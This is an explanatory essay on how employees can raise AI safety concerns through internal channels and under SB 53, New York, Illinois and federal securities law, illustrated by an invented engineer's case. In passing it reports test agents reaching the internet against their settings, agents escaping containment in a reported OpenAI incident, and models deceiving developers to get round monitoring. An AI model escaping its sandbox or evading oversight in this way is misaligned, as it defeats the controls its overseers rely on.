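
Suppose the security team confirms that the test machines can reach the internet, and the engineer's managers read the report. Two weeks later the route is still open because the managers don't want to delay a launch. The engineer's complaint is now about the managers' decision, and a second security report would go to people who already have the facts.

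Formal internal channels are a company's official routes for raising concerns, with set steps for investigation and reply. A channel may start with a hotline, a web form or an email to the compliance office, whose staff check that the company obeys the law and its own rules. Some channels lead to a committee of the board.

### How a channel differs from a security ticket

Someone triaging a ticket wants to know what is wrong with a system and who can fix it. A compliance investigator would want to know who left the network route open, what they knew at the time, and whether they broke a law, a company policy or a public promise. The investigator may read the managers' emails and interview them to find out. The company may then warn a manager or correct a public statement, as well as close the route.

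The channel also lets the engineer bypass the manager, who would otherwise be judging their own decision. Someone who uses a formal channel can normally expect to hear what the company did, whereas the security team can close a ticket with just the word "resolved".

However, interviews in a formal case may take weeks, while the network rule takes five minutes to change. It makes sense for the engineer to keep the security ticket open for the fault and use the channel for the decision. Anthropic separates its routes in a similar way. According to its *Voluntary Commitments*, staff have an emergency alert system for incidents, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's published safety framework.

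### From intake to closure

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, gives the most detailed public account of how a company handles a case. If the engineer's company worked the same way, it would aim to acknowledge the disclosure within two business days. Before assigning the case, it would check for conflicts of interest so that nobody who had approved the open route would investigate it. An investigator, usually from compliance, employee relations or security, would then gather documents, interview the people involved and try to determine whether anyone had broken a law or policy. If the allegations were serious enough, the company might also notify the board's audit committee.

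Next, the investigator would discuss the findings with human resources and take them to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. This looks like the weakest step, because that manager may be the accused person's boss and may also want the launch to go ahead. The engineer would get an update within 30 days of the first report, barring extenuating circumstances, and would hear when the company had resolved the case. For some complaints, including retaliation, OpenAI may also check on the person who complained 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

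All of this applies to what OpenAI calls misconduct, but the company handles "AI safety concerns" differently. The compliance team and technical experts review whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that this is already the case, or pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It sets no deadline and promises only to follow up when the review is over.

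One reasonable argument for treating the two differently is that people can honestly disagree about whether a model is safe enough to launch, and research meetings would become guarded if every disagreement led to an investigation. But the engineer could describe the same events as a safety concern or as misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its safety framework as a safety concern, and intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. If the engineer writes "agents can reach the internet during tests", compliance may find that the managers know about the risk and have accepted it. Writing "Managers have known for two weeks that our tests break company policy" is much more likely to lead to an investigation. A framework that OpenAI announced in September lets any employee flag misalignment for investigation, which may reduce the problem for concerns about how a model behaves.

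### What SB 53 requires

SB 53's rules on internal channels are in section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces. Subdivision (d) requires every frontier developer, large or not, to clearly notify covered employees of their rights. A company can keep a notice posted in every workplace at all times, provided that new hires get an equivalent notice and remote workers get one periodically. Or it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they receive and acknowledge it.

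An engineer may not know whether they count as a covered employee, and a poster in the kitchen is no evidence that the company considers them one. A company that sends individual notices has to decide who gets them, so receiving one is decent evidence that the company considers the engineer covered.

Subdivision (e) applies only to large frontier developers. They must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee can anonymously report a good-faith belief that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53's transparency rules. The test for protection from retaliation is stricter than good faith. The company must also update the employee each month on the status of the investigation and what it has done in response, so it needs a way to write back to someone whose name it doesn't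 know.

Each quarter, the company must share both the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, but it need not share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused. On its face, this exception doesn't forbid the company to show the accused person the disclosure. It also depends on what the employee alleges, so if the engineer writes that "someone senior" kept the route open, the report might go to that person.

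In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. xAI had trained a big enough model but wasn't known to have enough revenue. SpaceX bought xAI in February, and because the act counts affiliates' revenue, xAI probably now qualifies too.

### What "reasonable" leaves open

The act doesn't define a reasonable process. It sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, provides no appeal, and doesn't require anyone who understands AI to look at the evidence. A company could report every month that it was still reviewing the open route, and the engineer would have little basis in the act for objecting.

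LawAI points out that the act also doesn't specify who should run the channel. Employees may be afraid to use a channel run by in-house lawyers or by an executive who could be the subject of a disclosure. It would be hard to call a channel reasonable if an accused executive read every disclosure first, since lawmakers made an exception to keep accusations away from the accused. The case of in-house lawyers is less clear, because they know how to run an investigation but owe their duty to the company.

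Another gap is that SB 53 requires anonymity in the internal process but has no explicit rule on keeping an employee's identity confidential there, as Luskin (2025) notes in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. An anonymous reporter withholds their name from everyone, while a confidential reporter gives it to a few people who must not pass it on. If the engineer signs the disclosure so that the investigator can ask questions, the section does not specify who else may learn the name.

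It is also unclear whether employees who aren't covered may use the channel. LawAI thinks California's general whistleblower statute would protect them if they used the channel to report a violation of law, but that doesn't require the company to let them use it.

### Anonymity when four people could know

An anonymous disclosure hides the name but not the facts, and sometimes the facts identify the person. In the invented company, each extra detail reduces the number of possible authors:

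| What the engineer discloses | People who could have written it |
|---|---|
| Some agent tests break the published framework | 300 |
| Agents in group B reached the internet overnight | 25 |
| Six agents made 212 requests (log attached) | 4 |
| The manager learned of it on Tuesday at 10:15 | 1 |

The details that make a concern credible often also identify the person who raised it. In the third row, a manager guessing at random has a one-in-four chance of naming the right person. Two of the four may have been on holiday, which would raise the chance to one in two. The company may also have a record of who opened the log.

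The engineer has very little anonymity left. They asked the manager about the traffic in a chat message and then filed a report under their own name, so the managers would know at once who had gone to compliance. An anonymous channel works best for someone who hasn't mentioned the problem to anyone, but most people sensibly talk to a colleague before they report.

OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify anonymous users of its Integrity Line, the hotline it introduced in April 2024. This would prevent the company from tracing a report technically, but not from guessing who made it. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who made an internal disclosure, especially if they let only covered employees use the channel, and notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly bar them from trying.

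An investigator can help by requesting a month of logs from every server group, so that the request doesn't point to one night and one engineer. The engineer can also start with the second row of the table and provide the log later through the hotline's message system, but compliance may close the case first. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague.

### What the companies have published

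The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and, later, figures on how well they work. *AI Companies*, the campaign's main page, lists only OpenAI as having a public policy and no company as publishing outcomes. Anthropic has since published part of its whistleblowing rules. According to AIWI, that document covers only suspected violations of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), while separate, unpublished policies cover other misconduct and violations of law.

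Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit have no complete public whistleblowing policy, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Google and Meta have public codes of conduct that describe ways to raise concerns. Most other public information about the three companies' whistleblowing practices comes from their own survey answers. Google's and xAI's answers date from a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), before SpaceX bought xAI. Google reported no changes in 2026.

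| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | SpaceX's AI unit (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | RSP violations only | No; general code only | No; summary in code | No |
| Who may use it or has protection | Employees, interns, contractors and others working for OpenAI | Employees, board members and, it seems, research partners and evaluators | Current and former staff, contractors, partners, suppliers | Current and former staff, contractors, partners, suppliers | Not stated |
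| Subjects | Misconduct; AI safety concerns | RSP violations | Violations of law or the safety framework; other safety concerns; misleading claims | Same range as Google | Violations of law |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with replies | Yes, with replies | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no technical safeguards specified |
| Who handles reports | Compliance, employee relations or security | Responsible Scaling Officer by default | Board or audit committee, compliance or legal, and HR share oversight | For AI risks, a planned process ending with the Chief AI Officer and others | Compliance or legal |
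| Deadlines | Two business days to acknowledge and 30 days to update, for misconduct | None found | Seven days to acknowledge, 30 to update, 90 to finish | None found | None |
| Board access | Through compliance | No separate route found for complaints about executives | Yes | No separate route found for complaints about executives | None listed |
| Retaliation | Banned, including subtle forms such as isolation | Banned | Banned, with specific examples | Banned | Banned, but with no specific examples |

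The index scores each company's policy from 0 to 10 on each of 29 points. Anthropic averages 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. I would not choose an employer based on the differences among the first three. The scores combine public documents with the companies' descriptions of private ones, so Google can score higher than OpenAI without publishing its policy. A zero may mean only that the Future of Life Institute found no information.

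Some scores also seem inconsistent with the evidence. OpenAI gets 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes it. Google gets 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, although it told the institute that it does.

When a company publishes its policy, outsiders can find gaps that a survey would miss. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new text significantly or partially addressed eight of its 13 recommendations on the previous version. AIWI also compared the text with SB 53 and found no commitment to monthly updates, quarterly sharing with officers and directors, annual notice of employees' rights, or a separate process for accusations against senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of these things in practice, and the law applies whatever the policy omits, but an employee who reads only the policy won't know to expect a monthly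 update. OpenAI does go further than the act requires by not restricting its anonymous line to covered employees.

OpenAI's accounts of whether employees can report to the board are inconsistent. It told the Future of Life Institute that employees can report to a board member or committee, but its published list of contacts for misconduct includes neither. AIWI found no direct way for employees to take a disputed outcome to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Under Meta's planned process for AI risks, all reports would ultimately reach the Chief AI Officer, who may have made the decision in question.

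A company can have a good policy and still have a bad record. The institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams. Current employees will probably remember that better than the code of conduct. None of the nine companies in the index scored above 0 for measuring whether its system works, including how many reporters suffered retaliation. It is realistic to ask companies to publish such figures, since a 2024 study that AIWI cites found that 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

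### The case for reporting internally first

Speed is the best reason to report internally first. The company can close the route tonight, while an attorney general's office would first have to work out what the engineer's letter means. The company also has the transcripts and the people who can interpret them. LawAI thinks California's agencies still need to build or find the expertise to assess AI risks.

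An internal disclosure also keeps sensitive details inside the company, where a description of how agents got through a barrier is less likely to help someone else's agents do the same. The engineer avoids a dispute over the confidentiality agreement and, if the company does nothing, has a record that it knew about the problem.

Some evidence suggests that internal channels find real problems. AIWI cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies, in which a third of those that had lost money through misconduct uncovered over 80% of the loss through their whistleblowing channels. The figure is only mild support, because EQS sells such channels and lost money is easier to count than a badly run safety test.

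### The case against

Internal disclosures go to people who work for the accused organisation. AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, which advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially if company lawyers handle the reports. Those lawyers have no duty to pass a complaint to the government. Having a compliance team handle reports instead helps only if that team is independent, and AIWI couldn't tell from OpenAI's policy how independent the company's team is.

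An employee who reports internally alerts the company early that they are unhappy, which gives managers time to build a case against them before any authority has heard of the problem. Some legal protections begin only when a person goes to a regulator, and a company's own promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court.

AIWI supports this argument with research by Kohn and colleagues, in which internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That share alone doesn't show whether reporting internally is riskier, because it also depends on how many whistleblowers report internally. A 90% share would mean that internal whistleblowers face three times the risk of those who go straight outside if 75% of whistleblowers report internally, but about half the risk if 95% do.

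A recent dismissal shows why employees still worry about retaliation. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January 2026, after she had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this came within weeks of her objections, which included child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She denies the discrimination. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation is itself a message to everyone still at the company. Koch leads AIWI, so the paper is not independent of that organization.

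### Do the leaders already know?

AIWI suggests that insiders ask how likely it is that senior management is unaware of the problem, which is probably the most useful test. OpenAI's incident leaders didn't know about the agents' message board in early July 2026, and an internal disclosure that reached them could have changed their decision to restart the tests. By Andrew Harris's account, Microsoft's managers understood the weakness he had found and chose not to warn customers, so telling them again would have done little except remind them who had objected.

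The engineer's case is in between, because the managers know about the route but the board may not know that the company is breaking its published framework. A disclosure to compliance is worth making if it has a realistic chance of reaching the board. If the executive who approved the delay also controls the compliance office, the engineer has much less reason to start there.

AIWI recommends talking to an independent lawyer before taking a serious concern to any internal channel. That is sensible at this stage, because the fault is already known and fixing it doesn't depend on the engineer's warning. It would have been poor advice on the first night, when a quick message might have got the route closed before the next test.

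The engineer can also use more than one channel. SB 53 lets a covered employee go to a manager with authority over them, the attorney general or both, in either order. OpenAI's policy allows staff to contact an authority without telling the company first. The engineer could send compliance the evidence in the morning, so that someone can close the route, and write to the attorney general that afternoon.

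## When American law protects a disclosure

Suppose the engineer writes to the attorney general and the company fires them a month later. Whether the law protects the engineer depends on who disclosed the information, what it was about, who received it, and what grounds the person had for believing it. The disclosure has to meet the same statute's requirements on all four points. An engineer who sent accurate logs to the wrong person, or about a subject the statute doesn't cover, is not protected under that statute.

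Two sections of California's Labor Code matter most in the invented case. Section 1107.1, which SB 53 added, applies to frontier developers. Section 1102.5, the general whistleblower statute, applies to every industry.

| | Section 1107.1 (SB 53) | Section 1102.5 (general statute) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Covered employees of a frontier developer | Any employee |
| About what | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules | A violation of a law or regulation |
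| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate, discover or correct the problem | A government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the employee, another employee who can investigate, discover or correct the violation, or a public body holding an inquiry |
| Grounds | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable cause to believe |

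SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 fully in force, so an engineer who doesn't meet one of the four conditions for protection under SB 53 may still meet all four under section 1102.5.

### Who is speaking

Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. For whistleblowing purposes, the California Legislature defined these incidents as any of four events:

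- Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authorisation, and this results in death, injury, or damage to or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

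The definition of incidents that companies must report to the state is slightly narrower. It omits property loss from the first event, so a company generally doesn't have to report a theft of weights that cost money but hurt nobody. Employees who guard the weights may still be covered, because the whistleblower section uses its wider definition only to identify who is covered.

LawAI points out that "covered employee" could mean anyone with some responsibility for information security, only the safety team, or only the safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. The engineer maintains servers that are supposed to contain an unreleased model, so they have a good argument for being covered under the broad reading and almost none under the narrower readings. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the bill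 narrowed eligibility for its protections.

The uncertainty matters less if the engineer reports a violation of law, because section 1102.5 protects any employee who does that. Unlike SB 53's section, it also expressly forbids retaliation against someone the employer only believes made a disclosure. If managers guess wrong about which of four people wrote an anonymous report, the person they punish may therefore have a claim under section 1102.5.

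Neither section covers contractors, unless a court decides that they are employees. LawAI notes that SB 53 also doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation, even when they take part in a government investigation, so a developer could stop giving work to an evaluator that had talked to the attorney general.

### What the disclosure is about

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a right to warn about advanced AI. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

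SB 53 deals with part of this complaint by letting covered employees report a danger that breaks no law, provided that it results from a catastrophic risk. The definition is long, and every part of it has to be met:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) would materially contribute to the harm.
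- The harm is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

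The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from the use of a model with other software when the model did not contribute materially. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

These limits leave out some very serious dangers. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, and that a model that threatened hundreds of people through separate events at different times might not either. A cyberattack that a human criminal directs a model to carry out is not covered, however large. An employee who warns that a critical safety incident is becoming likely is protected only if they can show that the danger amounts to a catastrophic risk.

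The engineer would struggle to meet this definition. Six agents that fetched web pages when the settings prohibited it may have been evading control, but the engineer would also need reasonable grounds for linking 212 page requests to mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. An OpenAI employee who had foreseen the July break-in would have had the same difficulty.

A violation of SB 53 is much easier to report, because the law's transparency rules create several duties that a company can break. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Any frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model it deploys, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

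The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about how well they are following their frameworks. It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. In the engineer's case, the company could probably rely on that exception for anything it published before Thursday. Once managers had read the report, the exception would be much harder to use if the company told the public that its tests were sealed.

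The engineer may also be able to name other laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, invokes California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. If courts accept the theory, careless testing combined with a public assurance could break a general law as well as SB 53, and section 1102.5 would protect employees who reported it.

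### Who receives it

Under either section, an employee can report inside or outside the company, in any order. Outside the company, SB 53 covers reports to the attorney general and to "a federal authority". The law doesn't define that term, which LawAI thinks may not include members of Congress. SB 53 doesn't cover employees' reports to the Office of Emergency Services, although companies send their own incident reports there. Section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency, so an employee would be protected in telling that office about a violation of the law, but not about a danger that breaks no law.

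The same difference matters for someone in California who wants to answer the New York attorney general's appeal to AI workers. In a California statute, "the Attorney General" presumably means California's. A letter to New York's attorney general that reports a violation would fit better under section 1102.5, which refers to a "government or law enforcement agency".

Inside the company, a manager with authority over the engineer qualifies under both statutes. A security lead who can investigate the problem qualifies under section 1102.5, but under SB 53 the lead must also be a covered employee. The engineer may have no way of knowing whether the lead is covered.

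Neither statute lists journalists, social media or an organisation such as METR as recipients of protected disclosures. But LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A covered employee who warns of such a risk when nobody has broken a law may therefore be protected only for telling people who can't do much about it.

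### What the person had grounds to believe

An employee has reasonable cause to believe something if they actually believe it and the facts they know make the belief reasonable for someone in their position. The belief doesn't have to be correct. Even if it turned out that a director had approved the web access and that the framework allows such exceptions, the engineer could still have had reasonable cause on Thursday morning, after seeing the settings, the logs and a public web page loading on a test machine.

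Good faith requires only an honest belief. If a joke in a group chat convinces an employee that a model is planning to escape, the employee has good faith but not reasonable cause.

SB 53 sets a lower standard for using the anonymous internal process than for protection from retaliation. Each standard is reasonable on its own, since a company loses little by hearing a mistaken worry, and it is fair to expect some evidence from a person who accuses an employer of breaking the law. Together, though, they can leave someone who uses the process in good faith unprotected. Lawmakers could have avoided this by protecting every good-faith use of the internal process and keeping the higher standard for disclosures to the government.

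The statutes don't set a probability for reasonable cause, and it differs from the test a manager should use when deciding whether to pause a run. In the earlier example, a chat message that raised the chance of a real failure to 9% justified a pause because the disruption was small compared with the possible harm. A 9% chance would be weak grounds for alleging a violation, but the preserved logs and settings, which raised it to 67%, are much stronger grounds.

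Section 1102.5 also requires the belief to be about the law, so the engineer should read the company's published framework before writing and quote the sentence the test appears to have violated.

### Which companies SB 53 covers

SB 53's whistleblower section applies only to frontier developers, and it isn't always clear which companies qualify. In January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known ones, OpenAI and xAI. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, the act's threshold.

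The act counts the computing used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) or other material modification. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which puts the model over the threshold even though neither stage would exceed it alone. The definition doesn't mention computing used for failed experiments or for generating training data with another model, so a company could argue that these don't count.

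The act can still cover Anthropic despite Kaplan's statement, because one model over the threshold is enough, even if the company never releases it. A company qualifies as soon as it begins training a model that it intends to take past 10^26. Kaplan's word "most" also suggests that at least one Claude model released in 2026 crossed the threshold. Anthropic had already published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so it evidently expected the act to apply. Its revenue is far above $500 million, so it is probably a large frontier developer. LawAI's count of two is therefore probably out of date, although the public evidence about Anthropic's computing is indirect.

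An employee usually can't check any of this. If the company is below the threshold, section 1107.1 doesn't apply, even if the employee's mistake was reasonable. Section 1102.5 may still protect the employee, because it applies to every employer and depends on whether the employee reasonably believed there was a violation.

The model's size matters too. The whistleblower section covers danger from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including small ones. But the act requires a safety framework only for frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the engineer's unreleased model is below that level, breaking a promise about how to test it may not violate SB 53, unless the company wrote its framework to include smaller models.

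Kaplan also wrote that some of the models below the threshold had advanced the frontier. If developers keep making models more capable with the same amount of computing, a rule based on the number of operations will miss more of the most capable models. Lawmakers anticipated this and required California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, though the department can't change them itself.

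### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower statute, Labor Law section 740, is broader than California's in whom it protects and what they can report. Since 2022 it has protected former employees and individual independent contractors as well as current employees. It covers reports of anything they reasonably believe breaks a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The statute sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person can be enough. A contractor in New York who reports that a chatbot gives lethal medical advice could therefore have protection that a salaried safety researcher in California lacks.

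Section 740 is stricter about recipients. It protects disclosures to a supervisor or a public body, but before going to a public body, the person must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. This step isn't required if the danger is imminent and serious, or if the person reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't act. If the engineer worked in New York, two weeks of inaction by managers would probably meet the second exception.

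New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, seems to have no whistleblower section. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a federal draft bill with the state laws, and likens the bill's whistleblower section to those in California and Illinois without mentioning one in New York. The lack of a section matters less than it would in California, because New York's section 740 already covers contractors and reports of dangers that break no law. It also protects people who report violations of any law, including the RAISE Act.

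Illinois will have its own rules from 1 January 2027. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act bans retaliation against covered employees who report a violation of the act or a substantial danger to public safety from catastrophic AI risk, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains. It also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect good-faith disclosures of violations, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Good faith may be an easier standard for an employee to meet than California's reasonable cause.

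The Illinois protections will cover fewer disclosures in their first year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties on safety frameworks and audits don't begin until 1 January 2028. Until then, an employee in Illinois who sees their company break its published framework can't report that as a violation of the framework rules.

### Fraud on investors: Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

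No federal statute yet specifically protects AI safety disclosures, but two securities laws can cover some of them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, protects employees of companies with publicly traded shares and employees of their subsidiaries. The Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that the Act also protects employees of a public company's private contractors, though some lower courts have read that decision narrowly.

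The employee must reasonably believe that the information shows mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a violation of federal law on shareholder fraud, or a breach of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The employee can report to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company with authority to investigate, so an internal report is enough.

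This already matters at Google, Microsoft and Meta, and it will matter at other AI developers once they list their shares. For example, a listed company might tell investors in its annual report that it tests dangerous models only in sealed environments, while its managers know that agents have been reaching the web. An engineer who reported the contradiction to a manager could have a claim if a reasonable investor would have cared about it. A loose network rule is not securities fraud by itself, so the engineer would need to connect the logs to what the company told investors, which an ordinary security report doesn't do.

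The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers stronger remedies, but only to whistleblowers, whom it defines as people who have given information to the SEC. The property company Digital Realty dismissed Paul Somers, a vice president, soon after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He sued under Dodd-Frank, but in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him because he had not told the SEC before his dismissal.

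The order of events can therefore decide a case. Someone who writes to the SEC and then tells a manager can have Dodd-Frank's protection even if the employer punishes them only for telling the manager. An employee who tells only the manager and is then fired has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley or state law. This is one of the better arguments against always reporting internally first, although it applies only to violations of securities law.

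Dodd-Frank doesn't require the employer to be listed. Private companies also sell shares, often to their own staff, and can mislead the people who buy them. An employee of an unlisted AI developer could therefore report to the SEC that the company made a false safety claim to investors, even though Sarbanes-Oxley would generally not apply.

### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would create federal whistleblower protection specific to AI. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and would require only that they reasonably believe what they report. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else at the company with the authority to act.

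The bill covers two subjects. An "AI security vulnerability" is any failure or lapse in security that could allow someone, including a foreign entity, to acquire "emerging" AI technology (roughly, anything at or beyond the state of the art) by theft or other means. An "AI violation" is either an AI-related breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

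The first definition is about theft, so a software bug that only crashes a server wouldn't qualify. That definition would closely fit Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's security, and he would not have needed to identify a law that the weak security broke. The bill wouldn't clearly have protected him for sending a planning document to three outside researchers, because they aren't among the recipients the bill covers.

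The engineer's open route might also be a security vulnerability if the test machines held the model's weights and an agent could have sent them out. "Could potentially allow" is a low threshold, so the engineer wouldn't have to show that anything had been sent out.

The second definition covers a failure to respond to a danger, but not the danger itself. When the engineer first reads the logs, nobody has yet failed to respond, because nobody else knows about the danger. A company could argue that the law doesn't protect the first person to report a new danger but does protect a colleague who complains two weeks later. A court might reject this result as perverse, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding the danger itself to the definition.

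Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, find that the bill could also leave out evaluators under contract to test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI law. Those employees could be left out because the bill's first kind of AI violation has to break federal law. An engineer who reported only that the company had broken SB 53 would have to show that the violation was also a failure to respond to a danger, or rely on California's statutes.

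Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill, which has co-sponsors from both parties. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote in support to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee with jurisdiction over the bill. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in early November. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

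### Could Congress override the state laws?

SB 53 doesn't apply where a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, it. So far none does. Keith (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that there was still no comprehensive federal AI legislation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An executive order in December 2025 directed a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order doesn't repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a court.

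Two federal proposals from 2026 could affect whistleblowers by preempting state AI laws. A draft of the Great American AI Act, released in June, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. It included a whistleblower section, which the Future of Privacy Forum describes as protecting employees who report violations of federal AI laws. The FRONTIER Act followed in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill's preemption clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The clause would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting about catastrophic risk. The summary doesn't list a whistleblower section.

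On that description, California's ban on retaliation might survive, because it isn't about any of those three subjects. But it would protect much less if federal law replaced SB 53's transparency duties, since most of what an employee can report under SB 53 is a breach of those duties. Section 1102.5 would partly make up for this in California, because it also protects people who report violations of federal law. Employees in a state without a similar statute would not have that protection.

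That danger has lessened a little. On 19 November, Trahan released a new summary under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one, Broadband Breakfast reports. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

### The engineer's finding under the four questions

Assume that the invented company is a large frontier developer in California, that the unreleased model is above 10^26 operations, and that the published framework promises that such tests run without internet access. The engineer could have raised the finding in any of three ways:

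| | Chat message to a peer | Report to the manager | Letter to the attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking? | An employee | An employee | An employee |
| About what? | Some unexpected web traffic | Internet access that the framework rules out | The same breach, plus two weeks of inaction by managers |
| To whom? | A friend with no authority over the engineer or the problem | A person with authority over the engineer | A government office named in SB 53 |
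| On what grounds? | A first look at the log | Logs, settings and one repeated request | The same evidence, plus the report and its ticket history |
| Protected? | Almost certainly not | Probably | Very probably |

The message to a peer isn't protected, because it went to the wrong person, and a better message wouldn't change that. If the friend ran the security team, the message would meet section 1102.5's requirement for recipients, but "Is that expected?" would still be a weak way to allege a violation.

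The report to the manager is probably protected under section 1102.5, whether or not the engineer is a covered employee. Its weak point is that the engineer's Thursday draft mentions the test's settings but not the published framework, and breaking an internal setting isn't a violation of law. The engineer could add one sentence: "Our published framework says these tests run without internet access." That sentence would be good evidence later that the engineer believed on Thursday that the company was breaking its legal duty.

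The letter to the attorney general is strongest on all four questions. The managers have now had two weeks, so it is harder to call the open route an accident that the company was fixing. Both California statutes protect the letter if the engineer is a covered employee, and section 1102.5 protects it even if the engineer is not.

Small changes to the facts affect legal protection more than the quality of the evidence does. If the framework is vague about internet access, the engineer may have no violation to report and would instead need to show a catastrophic risk. A contractor's letter would fail on the first question in California but could pass in New York.

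## When European and British law protects a disclosure

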